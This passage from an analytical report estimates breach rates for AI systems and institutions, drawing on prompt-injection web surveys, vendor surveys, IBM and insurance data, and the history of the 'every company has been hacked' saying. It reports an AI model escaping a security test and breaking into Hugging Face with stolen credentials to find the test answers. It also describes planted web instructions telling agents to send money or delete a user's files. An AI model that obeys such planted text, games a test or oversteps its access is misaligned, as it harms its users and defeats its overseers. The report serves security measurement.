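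They then gave 13 models a sample of 100 pages to summarise, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did worst, following them in 8% of runs when given only the page's plain text, because that format doesn't show which sentences were hidden from human readers. Closed models, including OpenAI's, followed them in 0.6% of runs. These figures are a rough guide at best, since an agent that can make payments might behave differently from a model writing a summary.

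In April 2026 Google reported on its own search of Common Crawl. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and one was clearly a website owner's experiment. Some pages contained instructions for an AI assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

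Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which is the figure other people quote. But Google published no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Palo Alto Networks didn't give a total either. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes individual cases from the company's own monitoring of the web and sorts the attackers' methods into 22 techniques. Besides the scam advertisement described earlier, it covers pages with text instructing an agent to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a stranger's account. These are much closer to crime than a request for random numbers. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in real use, and it grades severity by the harm the text would do if an agent obeyed. One case it rates "critical" is visible text in the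 copyright notice of a personal website.

It is hard to tell how organised any of this is. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security firm Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. But shared templates may not be a sign of organisation, because website owners can copy simple ones from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and the most common was a request for random numbers, which appeared on 373 sites.

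The strongest evidence of criminal intent comes from two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes how the attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that AI agents would be more likely to find them. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

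All of these searches undercount attacks because they miss emails, most social media, anything behind a login, and sites that show their hidden text only to AI agents. A criminal who wanted to attack the electricity company's chatbot would do better to upload a letter than to publish a web page and wait for the chatbot to read it.

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

Another approach is to count the known flaws in AI software and see how many of them attackers have used. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2025, 4.4% of all flaws disclosed that year and 35% more than in 2024. They filtered the public register of flaws by keyword and had a language model check the results.

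This definition of AI is broad, and about half of the AI flaws since 2018 were in graphics processors and other hardware, including the driver software that runs it. Flaws in LLM tools and applications, which are closer to what most people mean by an AI system, numbered 756 in 2025. The yearly total also depends on how hard people look. It jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021 largely because Google audited TensorFlow, its own software for building models. Girnus and colleagues think the recent growth shows that attackers are targeting AI as it comes into everyday use, but a register of flaws mostly records the work of the people who report them.

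The US government agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only if it has an entry in the public register, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and owners can do something about it. In May 2025 it added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents. The catalogue has no category for AI, so any count of AI products in it depends on whether one includes products such as graphics drivers.

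Even a generous count would be much smaller than Trend Micro's 2,130. CISA added only about 250 flaws in all of 2025, less than an eighth as many. Those were in products of every kind, and many were in ordinary software from companies such as Microsoft.

Attackers may succeed against AI systems more often than the register suggests, because they may exploit flaws without anyone finding proof. More importantly, many of the break-ins described so far didn't need a registered flaw. The register doesn't list stolen API keys, and it usually doesn't list a company's server that an engineer forgot to protect. The Meta assistant's missing check would not normally appear there either, because it was a fault in one company's private system.

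### Why attempts don't give a breach rate

Strangers will almost certainly find an open Ollama server and try to use it. Over 1,000 addresses sent prompts to the four Danish decoys in 84 days. A real server in their place would have answered and had unauthorised users within days, whether or not its owner noticed.

That is close to a breach rate for servers with no password, but it can't be extended to other AI systems, because the decoys were designed to let everyone in. If the electricity company's server requires a login, it may receive the same requests every day and refuse them all. To estimate a breach rate for all AI servers, we would need to know what share of them are open, and nobody knows this even for Ollama. The 16,059 open servers would be 1.6% of a million installations but 0.16% of ten million.

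The web searches have a similar gap, because they count traps and not the agents that fell into them. A page that tells agents to send $5,000 does no harm if no agent with access to money reads it, while a single email to an assistant with the right access could do a lot of harm.

None of these measurements would catch some of the costliest attacks, such as the theft of METR's credits, because the attacker had a working key.

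## How many organisations have had an AI system breached?

Decoys record what attackers try, but they can't show how many organisations have lost control of a real AI system. Several companies have surveyed organisations to find out. Their results range from 13% to almost 90%, mainly because the companies counted different things and surveyed different kinds of organisation.

The lowest figure comes from IBM (2025), an annual study of organisations that have had a data breach. IBM sponsors the study, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries it out. In 2025, 13% of the organisations studied reported a breach of their AI models or applications. The share was just over 20% in IBM (2026).

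Other sponsors got much higher figures. Kroll, a risk advisory firm that helps companies respond to hacks, found 76%. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, found 77% in an earlier survey, described in BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI*. Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data, reported 64% of organisations that use AI in *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026). AvePoint, which sells tools for controlling company data and agents, reported the highest figures in *The State of AI 2026* (2026), with 88.4% for AI agents and 89.5% for generative AI.

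| Survey | Who answered | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | March 2024 to February 2025 | A breach of AI models or applications | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | March 2025 to February 2026 | A breach targeting AI models or applications | Just over 20% |
| HiddenLayer, in BetaNews | 150 IT security and data science leaders | One year | "Breaches to their AI" | 77% |
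| Kroll | 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers | Two years to late 2025 | A security incident involving AI applications or models | 76% |
| AvePoint | 750 people who manage data, security or AI programmes | 12 months | At least one of seven problems with AI agents | 88.4% |
| Kiteworks | 459 security, IT and compliance professionals | 12 months to spring 2026 | At least one of eight AI-related incidents | 64% of those using AI |

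All five sponsors sell security products or advice, so they benefit commercially from a high figure. But differences in definitions explain more of the spread in the figures than the sponsors' motives do.

### Leaks, mistakes and unapproved tools

AvePoint counted an organisation as breached if it reported at least one problem from a list, many of which can happen without an attacker. Half of respondents (50.1%) said an AI agent had improperly exposed or kept sensitive data, and 34.1% said an agent had acted without authorisation. The list also included poor logging (7.1%), which makes a breach harder to investigate but isn't itself a breach.

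Almost as many respondents (49.6%) said that malicious or untrusted input had manipulated an agent. This category is closer to hacking and includes prompt injection. But AvePoint's description also covers "unverified external data", so an agent that trusted a wrong price on a website might count.

The list for generative AI is even looser. The most common problem, at 40.1%, was an assistant producing content that was inaccurate, untrustworthy or altered, which nearly everyone who has used a chatbot for long must have seen. A third of respondents reported insecure code from a coding assistant, and a fifth had found staff using unapproved assistants. According to AvePoint, only 4.1%, or about 31 of the 750, said an unauthorised party had got into their generative AI tools.

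That 4.1% is the answer closest to a confirmed break-in. It is probably too low for breaches in general, because 39.6% said a prompt injection attack had got past the safeguards on an assistant, and some of those attacks must have given the attacker real control. Others may have been customers getting a chatbot to swear, or the company's own testers. The rate is about 4% if we count none of these attacks and could be as high as 44% if we count them all, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

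AvePoint also reports that 72% of organisations "very confident" of preventing unauthorised access to data had an AI-related unauthorised access incident. This is hard to reconcile with the 4.1% figure unless most of the people who got access were staff, for example because an AI assistant showed an employee a colleague's salary.

Kiteworks used a similar list, and the most common answers were again accidents and rule-breaking. Staff at 20% of organisations had exposed sensitive data to an AI service, and 19% of organisations had discovered unapproved AI tools. Prompt injection or other manipulation of an AI system was the least common, at 9%, or about 41 organisations. Only 64% of the organisations had deployed AI, so this is about 14% of those that had.

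Kiteworks' results are easy to misquote. In its sample, 64% had deployed AI and 64% of those had an AI incident, so about 41% of the whole sample had one. One box in the report gives the share with an AI-related incident as 80%, but everywhere else in the report that figure includes ordinary incidents such as ransomware.

AvePoint and Kiteworks both asked about prompt injection in 2026 and got 39.6% and 9% respectively. AvePoint's sample is split evenly between finance, healthcare and government, while more than a third of Kiteworks' respondents work in technology. That difference seems unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. More likely, many respondents were unsure what had happened to their systems and were swayed by the wording of the question.

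Kiteworks gives some evidence for this. It points out that 33% of respondents said they forward logs of AI access to a central system but only 29% said they produce such logs, which is impossible because an organisation can't forward logs it doesn't produce. Also, 49% couldn't name their log system without asking a colleague. People in that position can easily miss an attack or report one that never happened.

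Kroll's 76% is harder to break down, because its announcement doesn't define "incident". An incident "involving" AI might include a leak by an employee or a fraudster's fake voice call. The figure also covers two years. If the two years were independent and equally risky, the yearly rate would be 1 − √0.24, or about 51%. If the same companies had incidents in both years, it would be closer to 76%.

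Companies with weaker security report more AI incidents, even though they may notice fewer of them. Kroll found that 89% of companies that rated their security as very immature had an AI incident, against 54% of the most mature. The equivalent figures from Kiteworks were 91% and 34%. Good security probably prevents some AI incidents, but a company that has just had one may also rate its security lower. Kiteworks' scores are less prone to this bias because they come from counting security controls. But controls also stop staff from using unapproved AI tools, which Kiteworks counts as incidents, so its gap may have little to do with hackers.

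HiddenLayer's survey is mainly of historical interest. With 150 respondents, the margin of error would be about seven points even if the sample had been random. But the survey is useful for its finding that the companies had an average of 1,689 AI models in use. If each of a company's 1,689 models has the same independent chance *p* of being breached in a year, the company's chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁸⁹. This equals 77% when *p* is about 0.09%. A few giant companies probably push up the average, and breaches are not independent. Still, most organisations could have an AI breach in a year even if fewer than one in a thousand AI models were breached.

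### IBM's one in five

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines an AI-related breach much more narrowly, as an attack on AI models or applications, which should exclude leaks with no attacker.

IBM publishes other AI figures that readers could mistake for this one, but they don't measure how often attackers breach AI systems. A quarter of the malicious breaches in the 2026 study were "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malicious software. Unapproved AI tools played a part in 43% of security incidents, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

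The causes in IBM's 2026 study fit the cases of stolen keys and tampered software. The two most common, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data), applications or plug-ins. Organisations using open-source AI and those using a vendor's had similar incident rates, so buying from a large supplier doesn't seem to solve the problem.

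Bad cloud settings leave some doubt about what respondents counted as a breach. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* quotes IBM on incidents that come from gaps in basic controls and don't need a sophisticated attacker. Some respondents may have reported an AI server they found open to the internet, without evidence that anyone had used it.

The most expensive attacks were model inversion, in which the attacker works out private training data from a model's answers, at $6.07 million on average, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. These figures come from only about 120 organisations (a fifth of 602), which reported several kinds of attack, so a few very expensive cases could have changed either average a lot.

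IBM also found that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper controls on who could use their AI, while 40% of all organisations in the study had access controls on AI models and data. This implies that about 31% of the organisations without controls had an AI breach (0.20 × 0.92 ÷ 0.60), against 4% of those with them (0.20 × 0.08 ÷ 0.40). The true difference may be smaller, since people who have just had a breach are likely to decide that their controls weren't "proper".

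The rise from 13% to 20% in a year is also uncertain. In 2025 a further 8% of organisations didn't know whether anyone had compromised their AI, so the true share that year could have been from 13% to 21%, even if everyone else answered correctly. Only 60% of the AI-related incidents in 2025 led to compromised data, which would reduce the 13% to about 8% under Verizon's stricter definition of a breach.

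The bigger problem with both figures is that IBM studied only organisations that had already suffered a data breach. "One in five organisations" therefore means one in five breached organisations, and a headline that leaves out "breached" changes the claim.

### Converting to a yearly rate

To turn IBM's figure into a rate for all organisations, we need to multiply it by the share of organisations that have a breach in the first place. The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, estimates that about 9.3% of firms have a significant security incident in a year. The sum is then:

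9.3% × 20% ≈ 1.9% a year

Out of 1,000 firms, about 93 would have a significant incident and about 19 would have an AI system breached. With IBM's 2025 figure, the number with a breached AI system would be 12.

This is only an illustration, because IBM and Cyentia define incidents differently and nobody has checked that they describe the same kind of event. The result also depends heavily on the first number. Using the 43% of British businesses that reported any breach or attack in a government survey would give 8.6%, but most of them had only received phishing emails. Cyentia's figure is a better match for IBM's study, in which the average breach cost $4.99 million.

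IBM's sample could bias the 1.9% figure in either direction. Its organisations are probably larger than average and use more AI, which would make the figure too high. But the study includes only organisations that have had a data breach, so it would miss a company that lost only an API key and a few thousand dollars of credit, and there may be many of those.

### Organisations with no AI to breach

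Many organisations don't use AI, which limits the share that could have had an AI breach. In DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government survey of 2,112 businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, 4% were in the process of adopting them and 6% were considering it. Another 45% said AI wasn't relevant to them.

AvePoint's 88.4% can't be a rate for organisations in general. Its respondents all manage data, security or AI programmes at organisations with at least 50 employees, where AI is far more common than in a typical business. Even if the figure applied to every British business that had adopted AI, only about 19% of all businesses would have had an incident. Among larger businesses, 45% of which have adopted AI, the share would be about 40%.

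The 1.9% is a share of all firms, so the rate among firms that use AI is higher. It is about 9% if 21% of firms use AI, and about 4% if 45% do. Both rates are below Kiteworks' 14% for prompt injection and manipulation, but not drastically, given that a successful manipulation isn't always a breach.

The true ceiling may be somewhat higher. Staff use AI tools their employers don't know about, and a business may rely on a supplier's AI without thinking of it as its own. Intruders can also switch on a company's unused AI services, as in Mandiant's cases. The British interviews ended in December 2025, so adoption has probably risen since.

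### Breached in a test

Zscaler, the security company that found the two web campaigns aimed at AI agents, says that 90% of company AI systems were breached within 90 minutes in red-team tests, in which the owner has agreed to the attack. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many systems real attackers have breached.

If testers get an electricity company's chatbot to reveal customer data within an hour, the company has learned that it is vulnerable, but no criminal has the data.

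To estimate a breach rate from test results, we would also need to know how often skilled attackers make a serious attempt. If one system in 50 faced such an attempt each year, and 90% of the attempts succeeded, the annual breach rate would be 1.8%. If every system faced one, it would be 90%. The one in 50 is invented, because nobody has measured how often these attempts happen. Zscaler's figure does suggest that a skilled attacker could quickly breach many AI systems.

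### What insurers have paid for

Insurance claims are a useful check on surveys because a company must show a loss and an insurer must agree that it happened. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers claims made to Resilience, a cyber insurer whose clients have average revenue of about $2 billion. In the first half of 2026, Resilience had no losses from prompt injection, attacks on models or misuse of AI agents. Attacks that deceived people caused 85.3% of losses by value. AI probably made some of that deception more convincing, but in those cases the attackers were using AI rather than breaching an AI system.

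This seems to contradict IBM, since a fifth of breached organisations should have produced at least some claims. Classification probably explains part of the difference. IBM's main causes of AI breaches were compromised connections and plug-ins, and bad cloud settings, which an insurer would reasonably file under ordinary software flaws or poor controls. IBM's respondents also reported whether they had suffered an AI breach, which may not have been their most costly one.

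Kroll's findings on costs are harder to reconcile with the insurance claims. Kroll says that AI-related incidents cost 27% of organisations more than $1 million each over two years. Resilience had only about 11 claims with a loss per 100 policies in 2024 and 2025 combined, for cyber incidents of every kind. Companies pay some costs themselves before the insurance pays, and a large company may cover the first million dollars. Some costs, such as staff time, may not be insured at all. Even so, Kroll's respondents probably used a broad definition of an AI-related cost.

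Resilience is only one insurer, companies that buy cover may be more careful than those that don't, and claims can take months to arrive. Its data are decent evidence that expensive attacks on models and agents were still rare among large insured companies in mid-2026, but weak evidence about cheaper breaches such as API key theft.

### Public records as a lower bound

The best-known count of AI incidents isn't a minimum for the number of breaches, because most of the incidents involved no hacking. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents in 2024, up 56.4% from the year before. It took the number from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of all kinds of harm involving AI, including deepfakes and dangerous advice from chatbots. A 2025 announcement by Kiteworks calls them "privacy incidents", which makes them sound like data breaches.

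Security lists come closer, but their entries need sorting too. PointGuard AI's tracker includes thefts with real victims alongside the PraisonAI case, in which scanners looked for a weakness. Some cases are hard to classify even when all the facts are known. Resilience describes one from 2026 in which an OpenAI model escaped from a controlled security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. The model used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. This was a breach, but neither company thought anyone had meant harm, so it doesn't belong in a count of criminal attacks on AI.

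Even without the irrelevant entries, the records miss a great deal. One entry can cover many victims, as the one for the March attack on LiteLLM does. Kiteworks cites a count by the security firm Black Kite of 136 supplier breaches in 2025, which affected about 26,000 further organisations that nobody has publicly named. Such breaches typically took 73 days to become public. The count isn't limited to breaches involving AI, but attackers often reach AI systems through suppliers.

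Many victims also do not report breaches. Only 40% of British businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one outside the business. Data protection laws generally require a report when an organisation loses personal data, so a company that loses only an API key or a copy of its model may have no duty to tell anyone. METR chose to disclose that it was the victim of a $600,000 theft, but most of the companies whose keys ended up with resellers like Jet Night have not come forward, and some may still think their own staff ran up the bill.

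Britain has about 1.4 million businesses, so the estimated rate of 1.9% would mean roughly 27,000 of them had an AI system breached each year. No public list of AI breaches has close to that many worldwide. The lists certainly miss most cases, but the estimate is probably also far too high for small businesses, which make up most of the 1.4 million and mostly have no AI system to breach.

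## Where does the claim that nearly every institution has been hacked come from?

One firm in fifty has an AI system breached each year, far fewer than "nearly every institution". Most of the people who made that claim famous meant spies who steal trade secrets. They said it years before ordinary companies had chatbots, and they weren't talking about AI systems.

An early version of the claim dates from April 2009, when John Chambers, then chief executive of the network-equipment company Cisco, told a security conference that hackers had spared few companies or governments in the past year, according to AFP's *Cyber crooks hot on heels of computer users* (2009). The wording people repeat today came two years later.

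### Operation Shady RAT

In *Revealed*, published in August 2011, Dmitri Alperovitch, head of threat research at the antivirus company McAfee, divided the "Fortune Global 2,000" into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know". He probably meant the Forbes Global 2000, since Fortune's global list has 500 companies.

His report describes an espionage campaign he named Operation Shady RAT, after "remote access tool", a program that lets an outsider control a computer. The intruders emailed an attachment to someone with useful access at the target organisation. Opening it on an unpatched computer installed a program that read its instructions from comments hidden in the code of a web page. The intruders then moved to other computers and copied what they wanted.

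McAfee had gained access to one of the servers that sent those orders, and its logs went back to mid-2006. Alperovitch identified 72 victims in them, then cut the number to 71 after deciding that a South Korean government agency probably wasn't one. The logs included many more victims but not enough detail to name them. Of the 71, 49 were in the United States and 13 were defence contractors. The intruders had access to the United Nations for 20 months and to an Asian country's Olympic committee, on and off, for 28 months. Across all 71 victims, the average was about eight and a half months.

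That campaign was serious, but it is weak evidence about 2,000 companies. Fewer than 40 of the victims were companies, and the rest were governments, sports bodies, think tanks and other organizations. Even if all of those companies were among the 2,000, they would make up less than 2% of the total. The logs also recorded only successful attacks, so they don't show how many firms received similar emails and stopped them.

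Alperovitch was mostly relying on his experience. He had investigated break-ins at Google, about two dozen other companies, and Western oil and gas firms, and McAfee was taking on new cases almost weekly. He may well have known of many break-ins that never became public. But companies call in an investigator when they suspect a break-in, so his cases were bound to make break-ins look more common than they were.

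Alperovitch's claim had limits that were left out of later versions. It covered companies of significant size with valuable secrets, and said that each "has been compromised (or will be shortly)". SecurityWeek's *Massive Series of Cyber Attacks Targeting 70+ Global Organizations Uncovered* quoted the sentence at the top of the story without the words in brackets. Alperovitch also exempted organisations with nothing worth stealing. He set hacktivists aside as unsophisticated and opportunistic, and called ordinary cybercrime a more manageable threat.

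### How the saying spread

Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, told the same annual conference in March 2012 that there were only two types of companies, those that had been hacked and those that would be. Wohlsen (2012) reports in *FBI director* that Mueller was asking businesses to tell the FBI about attacks and promising to protect their privacy. His version does not mention breaches that companies have failed to notice. It predicts that the remaining companies will be hacked but gives no date, so it is very hard to disprove.

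James Comey, Mueller's successor, revived the claim that some companies had been breached without knowing it, and he blamed China. In a *60 Minutes* interview on 5 October 2014 (CBS News, *FBI director on threat of ISIS, cybercrime*, 2014), he said that big American companies either had been hacked by the Chinese or didn't know that they had. News outlets interpreted this differently. AFP's *Cyber crime costing US billions, FBI chief says* (2014) took it to suggest that China had "targeted" almost every major company, while The Independent's *FBI's James Comey accuses China of hacking into every major American company* took it to mean that China had broken in.

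Comey also compared Chinese hackers to a drunk burglar who kicks in the front door and knocks over a vase on the way out with the television. That seems inconsistent with so many companies failing to notice them. Perhaps he meant that the hackers were easy to detect, but many companies weren't looking.

A few months later Mike McConnell, a former director of the National Security Agency, said that the Chinese had penetrated every major American corporation, and that "we" had always found Chinese malware. John Pirc, a former CIA researcher who had started a security company, called this reckless. He had worked at large companies after breaches and couldn't say that China was responsible.

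Chambers returned to the subject in the World Economic Forum's *What does the Internet of Everything mean for security?* (January 2015). He repeated Alperovitch's two types almost word for word and applied them to companies in general. As evidence, he cited Cisco's finding that 100% of business networks had traffic going to websites that host malware. That finding doesn't show that all those networks were breached. In a company with thousands of staff, somebody will eventually visit such a site, but they may not download anything, and security software can block what they do download.

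Chambers had a lot to sell. The article urges companies to treat security as a "growth engine", and Cisco published its annual security report in the same week. McAfee had likewise released its report during Black Hat, a large hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and given the story to *Vanity Fair*. The FBI directors had no product to sell, but they wanted companies to cooperate, and a frightening threat helps an agency get its budget. These incentives explain why prominent people kept repeating the claim, but they don't make it false.

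*Chambers With A View*, written after American regulators adopted new disclosure rules in July 2023, says that Chambers first talked about this in 2015 and that it was shocking news then. But Alperovitch, Mueller and Comey had already said much the same, and Chambers himself had come close in 2009, so it can't have been very shocking. He adds that AI will make things worse.

### The objections in 2011

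The sharpest early criticism of McAfee's report came from a competitor, Eugene Kaspersky, founder of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Dirty, Shady RAT*, he called the report alarmist. He thought the malicious program so crude that a beginner could have written it, and said that other antivirus companies had known about it for months. His colleague Aleks Gostev classed the operation as a botnet, a group of computers infected through mass emails and controlled from one place. Richard Stiennon, an industry analyst, agreed that such a varied list of victims looked more like the result of spam than of careful targeting.

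McAfee replied that the attackers had sent the emails to chosen individuals and had been only as advanced as they needed to be. The second point is sound, because a spy has no reason to use a complex method when a simple one works.

These critics disputed how clever and important the operation was, but they didn't deny that the victims had been infected. Their argument partly supports Alperovitch's claim. If a beginner's program sent out in bulk could get into the United Nations, it is more plausible that most large organisations have had an infected computer, though less plausible that each of them lost its secrets.

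Gostev also said that some security companies had investigated these intrusions at the victims' request and never published the results. Those victims knew they had been hacked but kept quiet, so an outsider might have counted them among the firms that "don't yet know".

### A third type of company

By 2019 Alperovitch had revised the claim to add a third type of company, one that can successfully defend itself. Hackett (2019), in *Should Companies Bolster Their Cybersecurity by ‘Hacking Back?’*, quotes the revision and credits him with coining the original phrase. Alperovitch had by then co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that had gone public the month before. CrowdStrike needed customers to believe that protection works, whereas his employer in 2011 had gained from alarm.

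Richard Clarke, a former White House security adviser, and Robert Knake, who worked on cybersecurity policy under President Obama, made the same case at length in their book *The Fifth Domain* (2019). They found that fewer than half of the Fortune 500 had publicly reported a significant incident in the previous decade. The majority, they write, had either kept their adversaries at bay or persuaded their lawyers that the loss didn't need disclosing. This is more careful than the common summary of their view, which is that some companies keep hackers out. It still omits Alperovitch's original point that some companies might not have noticed a breach.

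They have full faith in only "a small number" of the companies, and say that certain others definitely lost their most valuable secrets. They claim to have solid evidence that some companies are "effectively managing" continuing attacks by the most advanced groups. In a newspaper essay the same year, they defined the third type as a firm that suffers little or no damage when hackers penetrate its network, so a company of this type can still have been hacked.

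Their examples are useful because they compare similar targets. Anthem, then the second-largest American health insurer, lost about 78 million customers' records in 2015. Over five years, the largest and third-largest, UnitedHealth and Aetna, lost about 12,000 between them, and UnitedHealth lost none to hackers. Clarke also told Hackett about NotPetya, destructive malware that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017. It cost FedEx, Maersk and Merck a great deal of money. Boeing and Johnson & Johnson also did business in Ukraine, but they had installed the relevant patch and were unharmed.

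A company spared by NotPetya could still have been breached by spies, who are harder to notice than malware that wipes computers. Firms with good records have also been breached since. In 2023 a ransomware gang published files it had stolen from Boeing. In 2024 criminals got into Change Healthcare, which UnitedHealth had bought two years earlier, and took data on about 190 million people. Clarke and Knake were probably right about these firms in 2019, but it is now true that the firms have "been hacked at some point."

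### The claim in 2026

Since AI models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the claim has mostly become a prediction that institutions will be hacked. The Atlantic's *Assume You Will Be Hacked*, published in June 2026, opens with its author thinking of withdrawing savings to buy gold. The title is sensible advice, since someone who assumes a break-in will keep backups and use different passwords, but it isn't evidence of how many institutions have already been hacked.

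The article's figures don't show that nearly every institution has been hacked either. Palo Alto Networks saw daily attacks on its clients rise fourfold between 2024 and 2025, but it was counting attacks, which its clients pay it to stop, rather than breaches. The ratings agency Moody's found that the time attackers take to exploit a publicly known flaw fell from more than 700 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, which is less than companies typically take to patch one. This is good evidence that exposure has become more dangerous. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports a similar forecast from three well-known specialists, who think AI is finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them.

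The claim closest to Alperovitch's original comes from Yochai Corem, an executive at Check Point, another security company. Jackson (2026), in *Check Point*, quotes Corem as saying that countless organisations have probably been hacked without knowing it yet. Corem reasons that criminals with AI agents can now break into thousands of places at once, far more than they have time to rob, so they have to work through a list of victims, and the ones further down haven't heard from them yet. This is a better argument than most versions of the saying have had, because it explains why intruders who want money would keep quiet, but Corem gives no figure beyond "countless".

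One case from November 2026 suggests the opposite. According to IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, the consultant David Kennedy described an attack on a client in which more than 30 kinds of AI agent got past two-factor authentication, stole data and encrypted the company's files in 14 minutes. The company noticed after about four and a half hours, because its systems went down. Criminals who lock a victim's files can't stay hidden for long, so faster AI attacks may cause more breaches but leave a smaller share of them unnoticed. The attackers also started with valid usernames and passwords, which fits the view of TrustedSec, the security firm Kennedy founded, that stolen credentials and ordinary ransomware remain a bigger problem for most organisations than flaws found by AI.

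Looser versions of the claim don't distinguish between hacking and other problems. In *Nothing is safe*, a column from the end of November, Simpson (2026) lists the CIA, Visa, the BBC, Ikea and about twenty others that had suffered "outages or hacks" in the preceding weeks, and says that rushed updates caused some of the failures.

Almost all of this concerns attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI systems. Corem's company reports that its detections of long prompt-injection texts rose fivefold between March and May 2026, but these are attempts, not confirmed breaches.

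### Four readings

People who say that nearly every institution has been hacked may mean any of four things:

- (A) At some time, an outsider has compromised at least one of its accounts or machines.
- (B) At some time, it has had a significant breach, with a real loss of data, money or control.
- (C) Intruders are inside it now.
- (D) Someone has breached an AI system that it runs.

Reading A is almost certainly true of any large institution. Suppose each employee independently has a 0.1% chance a year of having a work password stolen. With 10,000 employees, the chance that at least one password is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. With ten employees, it is about 1%. So the claim may be true of every large bank but false of most village schools, though both are institutions. To test A, investigators could search collections of stolen logins for each institution's name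 and then check whether the logins had worked.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Criminals Only Have to Be Right Once?* counts at least five steps that had to succeed in the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, from getting an email into an inbox to moving through the network unseen. Defenders could have stopped the attack at any of these steps.

The SolarWinds case shows how much A and B can differ. In 2020 it emerged that Russian spies had tampered with an update to the company's network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, which is enough for A. The US government later concluded that the spies had gone further at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The evidence for B comes from breach notifications, insurance claims, court papers and companies' own incident files, which miss anything that nobody noticed or reported.

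Claim C is much stronger than it sounds. The share of institutions with an intruder inside at any moment is roughly the number of break-ins per institution per year multiplied by how long each one lasts, in years. If spies broke into every institution once every five years and stayed for eight and a half months, as the Shady RAT intruders did on average, they would be inside about 14% of institutions on any given day, even though every institution would have been hacked within five years. Mikko Hypponen of the Finnish security company F-Secure once said that all of the Fortune 500 were "hacked right now", but he was counting breaches "big or small", which would include a single infected laptop.

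Testing the claim that nearly every institution has been hacked requires searching the networks of institutions chosen at random. Institutions that ask for a search aren't a representative sample, because many of them ask after seeing something suspicious.

Proving D requires a list of the institution's AI systems, including those that staff and suppliers use without telling anyone, and the logs, bills and key records for each one. Proving A, B or C doesn't prove D. Even at 9% a year, the higher of the earlier estimates for firms that use AI, a firm that installed its first chatbot two years ago would have had a 17% chance of such a breach.

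Speakers can move between these readings without noticing. Evidence for A is easy to find, and an audience that accepts A may end up believing C.

### Why it is hard to refute

Alperovitch's two categories leave no room for a company that nobody has compromised. A company that says it has found no intruder goes into the second category, and moves to the first if it later finds one. Breaches that come to light years later therefore support the saying, but a lack of reported breaches can't count against it. In a 2020 interview, however, Alperovitch treated that lack as evidence against the saying, remarking that "you don't hear about" breaches at some of the largest companies.

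A search that finds no intruder is evidence that there isn't one, and a better search is stronger evidence. Suppose we are 90% sure that a company has an intruder, and investigators who would detect one 80% of the time find nothing. The probability falls to (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1), or about 64%. A second, independent search that finds nothing lowers it to about 26%, and further searches would never bring it to zero. If the first search could detect only one intruder in five, the probability would fall only from 90% to about 88%.

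The claim is easier to test for a whole group than for one company. If the same investigators searched 200 randomly chosen institutions, found intruders in 24, and knew that they miss about one in five, they could estimate that about 30 institutions, or 15%, really had one. They need the miss rate to make this estimate, and they can measure it by having a friendly team hide in some of the networks first.

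That method works for C, and for D if it extends to the AI systems. It doesn't work for the claim that a firm was breached "at some time", because companies rarely keep detailed logs for more than a year or two, and intruders delete them. If someone quietly copied a firm's files in 2008 and left, there may be nothing to find.

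## How often are institutions breached, counting breaches nobody notices?

Nobody can search every network for old break-ins, but researchers can ask a random sample of organisations which breaches they noticed in the past year. Other evidence, such as how long intruders stay hidden and who finds them, helps us judge how many breaches the organisations missed.

### What British businesses noticed

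The British government runs the best survey of this kind. For the 2025/2026 edition, DSIT and the Home Office had the polling firm Ipsos interview 2,112 businesses, almost all by telephone. Ipsos picked businesses at random from a business directory and called each one at least seven times before giving up. It oversampled large businesses, because a simple random sample would have included hardly any, and then weighted the answers to match the actual mix of sizes, sectors and regions.

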